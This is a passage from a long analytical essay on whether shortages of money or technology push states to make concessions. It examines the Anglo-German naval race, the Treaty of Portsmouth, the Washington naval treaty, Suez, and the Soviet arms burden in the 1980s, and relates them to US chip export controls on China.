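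The steps Washington could take sooner are much weaker. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force and secret weapons programmes, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. These measures would make a broken promise more embarrassing, but the penalty would still be far too small by the model's standard. Patell and Guest hope that several of them together could still reassure a rival unsure of American intentions.

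They also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and AI systems that would refuse to help with an attack. Their formal model covers neither. A rival would have to verify that the restrictions worked and that no unrestricted systems existed, which would be extremely difficult.

A restrained government may also change or lose power. In the model, the rival holds back only if the chance of this is no greater than its loss from a preventive conflict divided by its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 10 from a conflict and 100 from domination, it attacks when the chance is above 10%.

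Uncertainty about the technology makes reassurance easier. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 30% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy China as an independent state. The overall risk is 7.5%, below the 10% threshold. A modest assurance that lowered the 30% figure could therefore matter, even if it would not satisfy a government certain of American dominance.

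### When a state concedes and when it gambles

A state that expects to decline slowly has less reason to take risks, and it also needs less trust to make a deal. Its rival can compensate it for each concession as it happens, for example by delivering chips every few months, and the weaker state can stop cooperating if the deliveries stop.

China's decline looks slow for now, since even a large loss of compute would add only a few months to the American lead. This would change if AI began to speed up its own development before China's factories caught up.

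If the decline is fast, the weaker state depends much more on the stronger state's promises. American assurances about chips are not very credible now, because Washington eased its H200 policy in January and then restricted rented chips in November. Beijing would have reason to ask for something that Washington could not take back as easily.

If China can narrow its AI gap with the United States by stealing models, it has less reason to attack Taiwan, but also less reason to accept limits in return for chips. Better security at American labs would remove that option. This could make Beijing more willing to concede if it expected to decline slowly or trusted American promises. If it expected a rapid decline and did not trust those promises, better security could raise the risk of a more violent response.

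## Cases in which shortage of money led states to give ground

The weak public finances that made German generals afraid to wait also led Germany to build fewer battleships, in effect a concession to Britain. Other states also gave ground while under financial strain. Japan gave up a large claim for money in 1905, the three biggest naval powers accepted limits on their fleets in 1922, and Britain withdrew from the Suez Canal in 1956. The important questions in each case are what ran short, who knew about it, what the state conceded, and whether it would have done so anyway.

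### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of its naval office. He wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than risk a fight. The race became much more expensive after 1906, when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and better armed than any earlier battleship. Both countries began building similar ships, and a 1908 German law set a pace of four large ships a year for the next four years.

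Germany struggled to raise money for battleships. Britain's government could tax incomes and wealth, and its 1909 budget proposed higher taxes partly to pay for battleships. The German central government had to rely on consumption taxes until 1913 and borrowed to pay for half of its dreadnoughts, according to an article on the arms race in 1914-1918-online, an academic encyclopedia of the First World War. Ferguson (1994), in *Public Finance and National Security*, blames the low revenue on Prussian conservatives and defenders of the member states' rights.

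Germany's lack of revenue slowed its shipbuilding only when the army also needed more money. The national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and the chancellor resigned in 1909 after failing to get new taxes through parliament, but the navy kept ordering four ships a year until 1911. The army then demanded more money to face Russia and France. Its budget rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £78.3 million in 1913, while the budget for building warships fell by 15%.

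| Spending in 1913, £ million | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 78.3 | 28.3 |
| Navy | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Part of the navy's budget spent on new ships | 11.4 | 17.1 |

Some of the slowdown in German naval shipbuilding would have happened anyway, because the 1908 law set the faster pace only until 1911. A new naval law in 1912 added three battleships to the plan. Germany kept building, but more slowly than before and more slowly than its naval leaders wanted.

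In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to seek a formal agreement. The British cabinet wanted Germany to drop the planned increase in its naval programme, and offered in return to help Germany gain colonies and to promise not to join in any aggression against it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused, because Germany would then have been free to defeat France. Tirpitz offered only to delay the first extra ship by a year. The Haldane Mission produced no treaty, and the German parliament passed the naval law a few months later.

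Britain had little reason to accept Germany's terms. It was ahead, it could afford to stay ahead, and the German army was already taking money from the German navy. In the contest with a spending cap, too, a limit on one side makes the other less interested in a deal.

Germany could not hide its financial difficulty, since both countries' parliaments debated their naval budgets in public. Winston Churchill, who took charge of the British navy in late 1911, tried to exploit this difficulty. He told Parliament in March 1912 that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also offered a "naval holiday", in which Britain would cancel five ships if Germany cancelled the three it planned for 1913. According to Maurer (2014), Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, the second time estimating that it would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million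 over three years. Germany's leaders consistently rejected the idea, although their treasury secretary had resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending. Tirpitz worried that the burden on taxpayers would make the German parliament receptive to a naval holiday.

Both countries held back to some extent anyway. *The Anglo-German Naval Rivalry and Informal Arms Control, 1912-1914* (Maurer, 1992) compares these years to a prisoner's dilemma in which decision makers on both sides concluded that they gained from mutual restraint in building battleships. By the spring of 1914, even Tirpitz thought that more ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. He still asked for another 150 to 200 million marks, mainly to make the fleet readier for war, and Bethmann Hollweg resisted, partly because of the cost.

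1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) is more sceptical about this restraint, arguing that the arms talks never had a chance and that German naval leaders were still struggling in 1914 to admit they had lost. On this view, the German navy got less money than it wanted, but Germany did not decide to concede anything. That is probably the better description of Tirpitz. But Bethmann Hollweg wanted fewer ships and better relations with Britain, and the shortage of money gave him an argument against Tirpitz and the Kaiser, whom he could rarely overrule.

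The other main explanation is the threat from Russia. If Germany had felt safe on land, it could have spent the same revenue on more battleships. The shortage forced it to choose between its army and its navy, and fear of Russia and France led it to choose the army. Because the concession was tacit, Germany got nothing in return and Britain could not count on it to last.

### The Treaty of Portsmouth

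Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904 over Korea and Manchuria and won nearly every major battle. The war cost Japan about 1.7 billion yen, more than six times the government's annual prewar revenue. Foreign investors provided roughly two-fifths of the money. Takahashi Korekiyo, the deputy governor of the Bank of Japan, sold four bond issues with a face value of £82 million, mostly in London and New York.

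Investors kept lending to Japan throughout the war. The first two bond issues paid 6% interest and the last two paid 4.5%, because Japan's victories had made investors more confident. Japan sold the last £30 million of bonds in July 1905, weeks before the peace conference. But another year of war would have required much more borrowing, and the army was also short of trained officers. It had suffered more than 70,000 casualties at the Battle of Mukden in March, while Russia could keep sending fresh troops along the Trans-Siberian Railway.

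After Japan's navy destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May 1905, Japan's leaders secretly asked the American president, Theodore Roosevelt, to mediate. At the conference in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, Japan asked Russia to repay the cost of the war. Sergei Witte, the chief Russian delegate, refused to pay any indemnity. Japan then offered to return the northern half of Sakhalin, an island it had just occupied, for 1.2 billion yen, and the tsar refused that too. Roosevelt warned the Japanese that fighting for another year would cost them more than they could collect.

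On 28 August the Japanese government decided to drop its demand for money from Russia, and the two countries signed the treaty on 5 September. Japan kept southern Sakhalin and got the railway in southern Manchuria, Russia's lease on Port Arthur, and freedom to act in Korea without Russian interference.

The Japanese public knew much less about the shortage than the government. Newspapers had reported repeated victories, and people expected a large payment like the one China made after losing to Japan in 1895. Riots broke out in Tokyo on the day of the signing, and the government imposed martial law. A government that hides its weakness from a rival usually has to hide it from its own people too, which makes a concession harder to defend.

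Shortage of money was probably not the main reason for Japan's concession. The government had told its delegates to treat Korea, the lease and the railway as essential, and the indemnity as something to get if possible. Japan also had no way to make Russia pay. France in 1871 and China in 1895 agreed to pay when enemy armies were surrounding or threatening their capitals, but the Japanese army was thousands of kilometres from St Petersburg.

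Russia was also in serious trouble. It had lost 15 battleships, and for a time it seemed that revolution would bring down the monarchy, as 1914-1918-online notes. The government needed foreign credit to avoid default, but French bankers had broken off talks about a new loan in March 1905. It got a very large loan in April 1906, after the war. These pressures helped bring Russia to the conference and probably made it readier to give up territory, but it still refused to pay an indemnity. Although it had lost nearly every battle, it avoided paying because it could fight on for longer than Japan, which was also short of money.

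### The Washington naval treaty

The First World War left Britain with about 12 times its prewar national debt, including more than $4 billion owed to the United States. Japan came out of the war richer, but its navy, which was trying to build a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers, took almost a third of the national budget in 1921.

The United States was richer than Britain or Japan and could have outbuilt both. It had planned ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and many were under construction. But the country had gone through a sharp recession, voters wanted lower taxes, and in 1921 Congress asked the president to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan. The limit on American shipbuilding was therefore almost entirely political, whereas Japan's was mostly economic. Britain could probably have afforded a few more ships but not a long race with the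 United States.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American ships, finished or under construction, with a total of about 846,000 tons. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that limited their battleships and battlecruisers.

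| | Capital ships allowed, tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The treaty also stopped nearly all building of capital ships for ten years. Britain, whose navy had been the world's strongest for more than a century, accepted equality with the United States. It also let its alliance with Japan lapse, as the Americans wanted. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. The United States gave up the large lead its shipyards could have built, and promised not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines.

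Hughes had an unusual advantage, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams. In late November they learned that Tokyo would let its delegates accept 60% if necessary, so Hughes could hold out for that figure with little risk that the talks would fail. The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Likewise, in the earlier example of hidden budgets, the risk of asking for too much disappeared once one side was certain that the other was poor.

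Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw the shortage as a reason to avoid war with the United States altogether. He argued that Japan could not fight without money and that only America could lend it enough. Many of his officers disagreed and never accepted the lower ratio.

Money does not fully explain this case either. People in all three countries were tired of war and widely blamed the last one on arms races. In return for accepting 60%, Japan got an assurance that the United States would not strengthen its bases in the western Pacific, which meant a smaller fleet could defend Japan's home waters. Still, it's hard to see why the three governments would have scrapped so many ships if they could easily have afforded them. Financial strain on all three made the treaty possible, as in the bargaining example in which the cost of competing doubles for both sides. The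 terms favoured the United States because everyone knew it could win a race if it chose to pay for one.

The agreement lasted nearly 15 years, but it had gaps. It did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller warships, so all three navies turned to building those. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. By then the Japanese government was borrowing heavily at home to rearm, so its budget no longer seemed to require the limit, and nationalist officers had much more power than in 1922.

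### The Suez crisis

Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned to retake the canal by force. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France began their attack two days later. The United States was Britain's closest ally, but for a few weeks it acted as Britain's main opponent over the operation.

Britain was short of dollars rather than money in general. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, notes that its current account was in surplus throughout the crisis, meaning it earned more abroad than it spent there. But the government had fixed the value of the pound at $2.80, and foreigners held a lot of pounds. When they sold, the Bank of England had to buy the pounds with its dollar reserves to keep the price from falling. It tried to keep at least $2 billion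 in reserve, because it thought that if reserves fell lower, investors would expect the pound to lose value soon and rush to sell.

Britain's reserves fell slowly through October and much faster once the fighting began. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had met the American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, in September and came home confident of American help, although Humphrey had promised nothing. Britain therefore entered the war without arranging the credit it would need.

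On 6 November the cabinet agreed to a ceasefire. The United States also wanted a complete withdrawal, and until it got one, it would not lend Britain money or support its request to borrow a large sum from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Humphrey replied to British appeals that he would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

Britain also faced a deadline, because on 4 December Macmillan would have to announce the losses for November, which had taken the reserves below $2 billion. On 3 December the government announced that it would withdraw its troops. That day Humphrey proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF immediately and arrange to borrow another $739 million if needed. The total of $1.3 billion was far more than he had been willing to discuss that morning. The IMF's board soon approved the request, and the run on the pound ended.

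The British public and most investors did not know how large the losses were until Macmillan announced them. Several historians say he told the cabinet on 6 November that Britain had lost about £100 million in a week, roughly three times the true amount. If so, Macmillan, who wanted to stop the war, exaggerated the shortage to persuade his colleagues. Bethmann Hollweg similarly used Germany's finances against Tirpitz. A shortage can help people in government who already want to concede, whether or not it forces the state to do so.

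Britain had other reasons to agree to a ceasefire in November. The United Nations had condemned the attack by a large majority, the Soviet Union had vaguely threatened rocket attacks, and British opinion was deeply divided. The war had also blocked the canal and cut off much of Western Europe's oil.

The December withdrawal is much stronger evidence that the money mattered. By then the ceasefire had held for almost four weeks, and the American offer came on the day Britain gave in. France also withdrew, although it faced no comparable run on its currency. But France could hardly have stayed in Egypt without Britain, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of what Britain would have done with enough dollars.

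### Who could relieve the shortage

In the first three cases, states gave up secondary aims. Germany put its army before its fleet, Japan got what it wanted in Korea and Manchuria, and the naval powers in 1922 all kept enough ships to defend themselves. But Britain gave up the whole purpose of its operation at Suez, probably because its opponent could end the shortage in a single day and refused to until Britain gave in.

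| Case | Who could have relieved the shortage | Form of the concession |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1912–14 | The German parliament and member states | Fewer new battleships, without an agreement |
| Japan, 1905 | Private lenders, mainly in London and New York | A peace treaty without an indemnity |
| Naval powers, 1922 | Each country's taxpayers, and American lenders | A treaty with fixed ratios |
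| Britain, 1956 | The United States, directly and through the IMF | Withdrawal of all troops |

China's chip shortage looks most like Suez, because the United States controls exports of the best chips. But Britain needed help before a fixed date, and the American promise worked almost as soon as Macmillan announced it. Chips take months to deliver and install, and Washington could stop deliveries at any time. Britain could also trust that the United States wanted the British economy to recover, since they were allies against the Soviet Union, while Beijing has no such reassurance. A shortage of money at Chinese labs would be closer to the German or Japanese case, since Chinese banks, investors and the state could relieve it without asking Washington.

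### Where AI differs from warships

The Washington treaty worked partly because battleships are easy to count. A battleship took several years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch, and the treaty named the ships each navy could keep. AI chips are harder to count because they are small, easy to move and available for rent in other countries. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of compute, so states could keep disputing a ratio like Japan's 60%.

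Battleships also had no civilian use. When governments scrapped them, they saved the cost of crews, repairs and replacements and lost no revenue. A data centre can train a dangerous model one month and serve ordinary customers the next. Limits on compute would therefore save both countries money but also reduce their revenue, unless an agreement could restrict only some uses. If an agreement capped only the largest training runs, companies would probably spend the money on smaller runs, better algorithms and more inference, much as navies built cruisers after the 1922 treaty limited battleships.

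Ownership also matters, because a limit on AI would free much less public money than a limit on warships. The naval powers paid for their fleets with taxes and government loans, so a minister who agreed to build fewer ships could spend the savings on something else. The difference is one of degree, since private shipyards also depended on the naval race. Tirpitz's side worried that a naval holiday would leave German shipyard workers unemployed, and 1914-1918-online lists pressure from industry among the reasons neither Britain nor Germany would give up the core of its programme. But no American official has power over a Microsoft data centre comparable to Churchill's power to cancel a British battleship.

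### The cases that are missing

The four cases in this section were chosen because the state gave ground, so they make shortages look more powerful than they are. Other states under pressure did not give ground. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 although it was deep in debt and knew that sanctions would follow. North Korea kept working on nuclear weapons through a famine. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were under severe pressure and chose war. Adding the Soviet Union's retrenchment in the 1980s would not correct the bias, because it would be chosen for the same reason as the other four.

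A list of such cases can be misleading if it leaves out how often states with healthy finances also give ground. Suppose, as a rough example, that 100 states in arms races run short of money and 20 make a major concession within five years. Those 20 cases would be enough to fill a book, but if 15 out of every 100 states with healthy finances also make such concessions, the shortage has raised the chance by only five percentage points. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for arms races, partly because historians write much less about budget problems that changed nothing.

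Comparisons within each case are more useful. Germany was already short of revenue in 1909 but kept building four large ships a year, so the shortage was not enough to slow construction until the army claimed the money. Russia could not get a loan in Paris in March 1905 but still refused to pay Japan anything that summer. The British government watched its reserves fall for weeks before it attacked at Suez, and it gave up the canal only after learning that the United States would not help.

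## The Soviet Union and the cost of the arms race in the 1980s

People who believe a rich state can force concessions from a rival by outspending it usually cite the Soviet Union. The United States began a large military build-up around 1980, when the Soviet economy was already slowing. In December 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Over the next few years he gave up control of Eastern Europe. As with the earlier cases, a fair test of this belief has to include the years when the Soviet Union was under strain and conceded nothing.

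### How heavy the burden was

Western governments did not believe Moscow's published defence budget, so the CIA made its own estimate. Its analysts worked out how many missiles, ships, soldiers and other military resources the Soviet Union had, multiplied each by its likely cost in roubles, and divided the total by their estimate of national output. A mistake at any step changed the result.

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in the mid-1970s, explaining that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had thought and so the same weapons cost more to make. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article from the early Carter years, inferred that the agency must also have raised its estimate of the number or quality of Soviet weapons. The CIA's explanation implied that the Soviet Union was under more strain but no stronger, whereas the article's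 inference implied that it was stronger as well. Congress was still holding hearings on the estimates in 1980, when Becker (1980) testified about their meaning and validity in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Defence as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, before the revision | Mid-1970s | About 6% |
| CIA, after the revision | 1967–77 | 11–13% |
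| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Early 1980s | 15–17% |
| Clifford Gaddy, from the share of workers in defence | Early 1980s | 20% |
| Oleg Baklanov, party secretary for the defence industry | Late 1980s | Under 12%, later up to 15% |
| Gorbachev | Late 1980s | 20% |

People inside the Soviet system also disagreed about the figure. Baklanov, who opposed defence cuts, and Gorbachev, who wanted them, each gave a figure that suited his case.

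The size of the Soviet economy was as uncertain as the size of the army. The CIA calculated that Soviet forces in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, about 15% more than the United States spent. If American defence spending was 6% of American output, Soviet defence cost the equivalent of about 7%. That would be about 12% of Soviet output if the Soviet economy was 57% as large as the American one, its peak according to the CIA, and about 17% if it was only 40% as large. The agency's own economists have criticised the 57% figure as much too high.

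*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) puts Soviet defence spending at 15–20% of GDP and about 40% of the state budget. It also puts the burden at no less than four times the American level, which seems too high. American defence spending was 6.7% of output in 1986, so two to three times is closer. The Soviet burden was still enormous for peacetime, and a far larger share of output than China spends on AI today.

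### Growth, oil and foreign debt

The burden grew mainly because the economy slowed. Soviet military spending rose by 4% to 5% a year between 1967 and 1977, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. A newer American estimate, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* in March 1986, put the growth at only about 2% a year and dated the slowdown to 1974. So the Soviet Union does not seem to have answered the American build-up of the early 1980s with one of its own. In Richardson's terms, it reacted little to the other side's arms even as the strain of its own increased.

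Soviet growth rates fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, according to CIA data that probably overstate Soviet performance. The US government knew about the slowdown, which the CIA had announced to the press in 1964. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) discusses the common charge that economists and the CIA nevertheless failed to foresee a collapse.

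Oil and gas exports earned the Soviet Union most of its dollars, and the oil price fell by about half in 1986 after Saudi Arabia raised production. The government borrowed abroad to cover part of the loss, and its foreign debt roughly doubled between 1985 and 1990. The figures below come from Brooks and Wohlforth.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
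| Budget deficit, share of GDP | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% |
| Government's domestic debt, share of GDP | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% |
| Balance of payments in convertible currencies, $ billion | +0.6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 |

The growth in 1986 was due to a good harvest. Gorbachev caused some of the later damage by spending heavily to speed up the economy, which produced almost no extra growth. The worst fiscal trouble came after the missile treaty, which makes it hard to explain the treaty by money alone. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, made its most important concession in February 1987, the latest full-year deficit was only 2.4% of GDP.

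### The argument from economic decline

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that long decline, more than any single bad year, pushed the Soviet Union to cut its commitments abroad. Its economy had never come close to that of the United States, its one obvious rival, and it could keep up only by spending an ever larger share of its output on defence. It also sold energy and raw materials to its Eastern European allies in exchange for goods often too poorly made to sell elsewhere, and spent about 2% of GDP on foreign aid.

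Their second argument is that the Soviet Union fell behind in technology because it was isolated from international research and production. From the late 1970s, Western companies in electronics, computing and aerospace increasingly shared research and spread production across several countries. Soviet factories were cut off from these networks, partly because Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers in 1987, while the United States made almost 8.7 million. The Soviet Union could buy or steal individual machines and designs, but this was no longer enough to keep up. It legalised foreign investment in 1987, and Soviet officials recognised that the West would relax its export restrictions only if Soviet foreign policy became less threatening.

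The Soviet Union's exclusion from Western technology is the part of the case that most resembles American chip controls. It gives some support to the idea that being shut out of a technology can make a government more accommodating. But Moscow began its retreat without any firm promise of Western technology or capital, so it was hardly retreating in exchange for them.

Brooks and Wohlforth test whether new ideas were responsible by looking at officials who disliked them. Most of these hard-liners went along with Gorbachev, which suggests that economic strain mattered even to people who did not share his thinking. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in December 1987 that his country was in trouble. "That is why we made such a lopsided deal," he said. During later talks on long-range weapons, the head of the Military-Industrial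 Commission told colleagues that, given the state of the economy, the Soviet Union could accept a two-to-one disadvantage or worse.

Some of this evidence comes from memoirs and interviews produced after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when everyone knew the outcome. However, most of the hard-liners said the country could not have carried on, even though they blamed Gorbachev for the collapse and had good reason to claim otherwise. A more serious weakness is that officials who went along with a policy might never have chosen it themselves. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that other people were already taking the lead, and they do not claim to explain each bargaining position. Their theory explains the general direction of Soviet policy much better than it explains any one decision.

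### Whether Star Wars forced Moscow's hand

A narrower claim is that one American programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), deserves the credit. President Reagan announced it in March 1983 as research into weapons, some of them based in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It soon became known as Star Wars. According to books such as Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994), SDI convinced Soviet leaders that they could not afford another technological race, so they sought terms. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, claims only that he thinks it played some role in ending the Cold War.

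The best evidence for the claim is Gorbachev's warning to the Politburo on 4 October 1986, a week before he met Reagan in Reykjavik. He said the next round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet capabilities "and we will lose it". He said this in private at the time, so hindsight cannot have coloured the remark.

Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that most writing on SDI has relied almost entirely on American sources. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. He found that Soviet planners barely took SDI into account until about 1985. In July of that year, the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. Most of the projects in them already existed, including the Moscow missile defence system and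 a space-based laser called Skif, which both dated from the 1970s. Industry had regrouped these projects to get more reliable funding, though the result looked like an effort to match SDI. The decision did not commit the government to deploying anything.

Soviet scientists were sceptical of the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had cheaper ways to respond, such as missiles that burned their fuel faster, decoys and anti-satellite weapons. One package of anti-satellite projects cost less than 1% as much as the 1985 space programme. Podvig concludes that SDI probably put no measurable extra strain on the Soviet economy. He also thinks it delayed arms control by helping Soviet hard-liners argue for more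 weapons.

Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relies mainly on what industry built and tested. That is good evidence of what SDI cost Moscow, but weaker evidence of what Gorbachev feared it might cost later. The two findings are compatible, because Gorbachev may have feared an expensive race in 1986 and then learned that he could avoid most of it. If so, the threat helped persuade him to negotiate at first, but influenced him much less once his experts had studied it.

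### From Reykjavik to the missile treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev would accept these cuts only as part of a package that also confined research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

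In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan called the package a "major step backward", because he and Gorbachev had agreed in Geneva the year before to speed up work on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's concession in 1987 was therefore smaller than it looks, since the demand he dropped was partly one he had added in 1986.

Soviet and American documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) record the next steps. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told their hosts that the talks could not advance as a package. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum recommending that he separate the issues.

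Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major new offer could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear tests, and an announcement would limit the damage to its image in Europe. He did not base his case on the economy or on SDI. The Politburo agreed the next day. The defence minister, who later criticised the treaty, was among those who spoke in favour.

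By then the Soviet leadership had some reason to think it could cope with SDI. Two days after the Reykjavik summit, it had asked for proposals on countermeasures, and by late January it had a study of several scenarios. In one, the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences after both sides had halved their long-range forces. But the government did not formally approve the countermeasures until the summer, so they probably made the February decision easier but were not the reason for it.

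Gorbachev made further concessions in April, when Shultz asked for the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles too, including the new Oka, which had a range of only 400 kilometres by Soviet accounts. Gorbachev agreed, and offered to abolish the whole class worldwide and accept more thorough inspections than the Americans had planned. Shultz did not have the authority to accept at once. Two days later, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the talk was "good but empty", apparently without mentioning his offer on shorter-range missiles. He presented the wider ban to his colleagues in July, after NATO had adopted it.

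Under the INF Treaty, signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 239 Oka missiles, which angered many officers. Moscow got neither a limit on SDI nor the treaty on long-range weapons that Gorbachev had hoped to sign in 1988.

The INF Treaty removed the American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, which Soviet leaders feared more than almost any others. For that reason, the Soviet military supported the treaty overall. The imbalance in missiles destroyed is therefore a poor measure of who conceded more. The treaty did not immediately relieve the Soviet budget, since Gorbachev kept supporting higher military spending until 1988.

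### Money or leadership

Economic pressure might explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but it does not explain why he dropped the link with SDI in February. The Soviet Union had the same leader and much the same economy four months earlier at Reykjavik, when he insisted on the link. Between the two dates, Reagan's political position weakened, Soviet experts looked more closely at SDI, and Gorbachev learned that the package would not get him an agreement.

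The longer record also suggests that the cost of defence was not enough on its own to make the Soviet Union retreat. Defence took 11% to 13% of output through most of the 1960s and 1970s without forcing a retreat. Moscow signed limits on nuclear weapons in 1972, but its economy was in better shape then. In late 1983, when defence took 15% of output or more, Moscow walked out of the arms talks as American missiles began to arrive in Europe. It returned after a year without changing its main positions.

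The strain still affected Soviet policy before 1985. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors held down the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 the leadership decided that it could not afford to send troops into Poland. But they did not offer the West anything substantial in return for relief.

A new leader was not enough by himself to bring about military restraint either. Gorbachev began by planning to raise military spending, escalate the war in Afghanistan and send more arms to allies in the developing world. He expected faster economic growth to pay for all this. By 1988 it was clear that growth would not cover the cost, and in December he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops. His colleagues considered revealing how much defence really cost, to head off criticism at home. Gorbachev refused, because the cut would look absurdly small next to the true figure. Economic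 pressure explains these later concessions much better than it explains the missile treaty.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista puts more weight on ideas that scientists and arms control advocates carried across borders. Velikhov's circle, for example, worked closely with American scientists on public reports about SDI, and Podvig thinks its secret report for the defence industry almost certainly reached the same conclusions. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued for dropping the package at a public forum in Moscow in February 1987. Contacts between governments could matter too. A book by Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton argues that the superpower summits greatly reduced each side's sense of threat, according to the National Security Archive (2017), where both are researchers.

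Evangelista doubts that the Soviet military helped start the reforms, but he agrees that growing shortages weakened the opposition to them. His account of how the reforms proceeded is therefore fairly close to that of Brooks and Wohlforth, though they disagree about how the reforms began. The scientists gave Gorbachev reason to believe he could stop fighting SDI without endangering the country, and the shortages made it harder for his opponents to propose an alternative. A leader who trusted the old policy could have ignored the scientists, and several earlier leaders had lived with the shortages.

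The case therefore supports a modest version of the original claim. Economic strain made a new leader willing to consider options that his predecessors had rejected, but it did not determine when he would act or whether he would choose them. The economy clearly worsened in the mid-1970s, and the Politburo was discussing the decline by 1980. Brooks and Wohlforth do not think the delay was especially long for such a large change of policy, but an American negotiator would have had to wait through three Soviet leaders and two years of a fourth for results.

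## What chip limits have won in talks between the United States and China

Limits on chip sales have won the United States very little in talks with China. They have been in place for a little over four years, far less time than economic strain took to change Soviet policy. Washington has tightened its controls, relaxed them and tightened them again, and Beijing does not appear to have accepted any limit on AI in return for chips. The clearest concession under pressure came from the United States, which gave up some of its technology controls in 2025 to regain supplies of Chinese rare earths after American factories ran short.

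| Episode | Chips | Other goods | AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 2025 | US stops sales, then allows them; China discourages purchases | China speeds up rare-earth exports | Nothing |
| Busan truce, October 2025 | US suspends a wider export blacklist | China suspends new rare-earth controls and buys soybeans; US cuts tariffs | Nothing |
| H200, from December 2025 | US allows sales; China blocks most imports | Nothing known | Nothing |
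| Washington summit, September 2026 | Nothing | Progress on tariffs and a longer truce | A channel for reporting incidents, and more talks |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | US restricts rented chips | China keeps minerals flowing for two more months | An unwritten understanding on military decisions |

None of these episodes is a clean test, because tariffs, farm goods and American elections affected the talks at the same time as chips.

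### Controls outside the talks, 2022–24

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. The Biden administration treated these controls as a matter of national security and refused to negotiate over them, so nobody found out what Beijing would have conceded to have them lifted.

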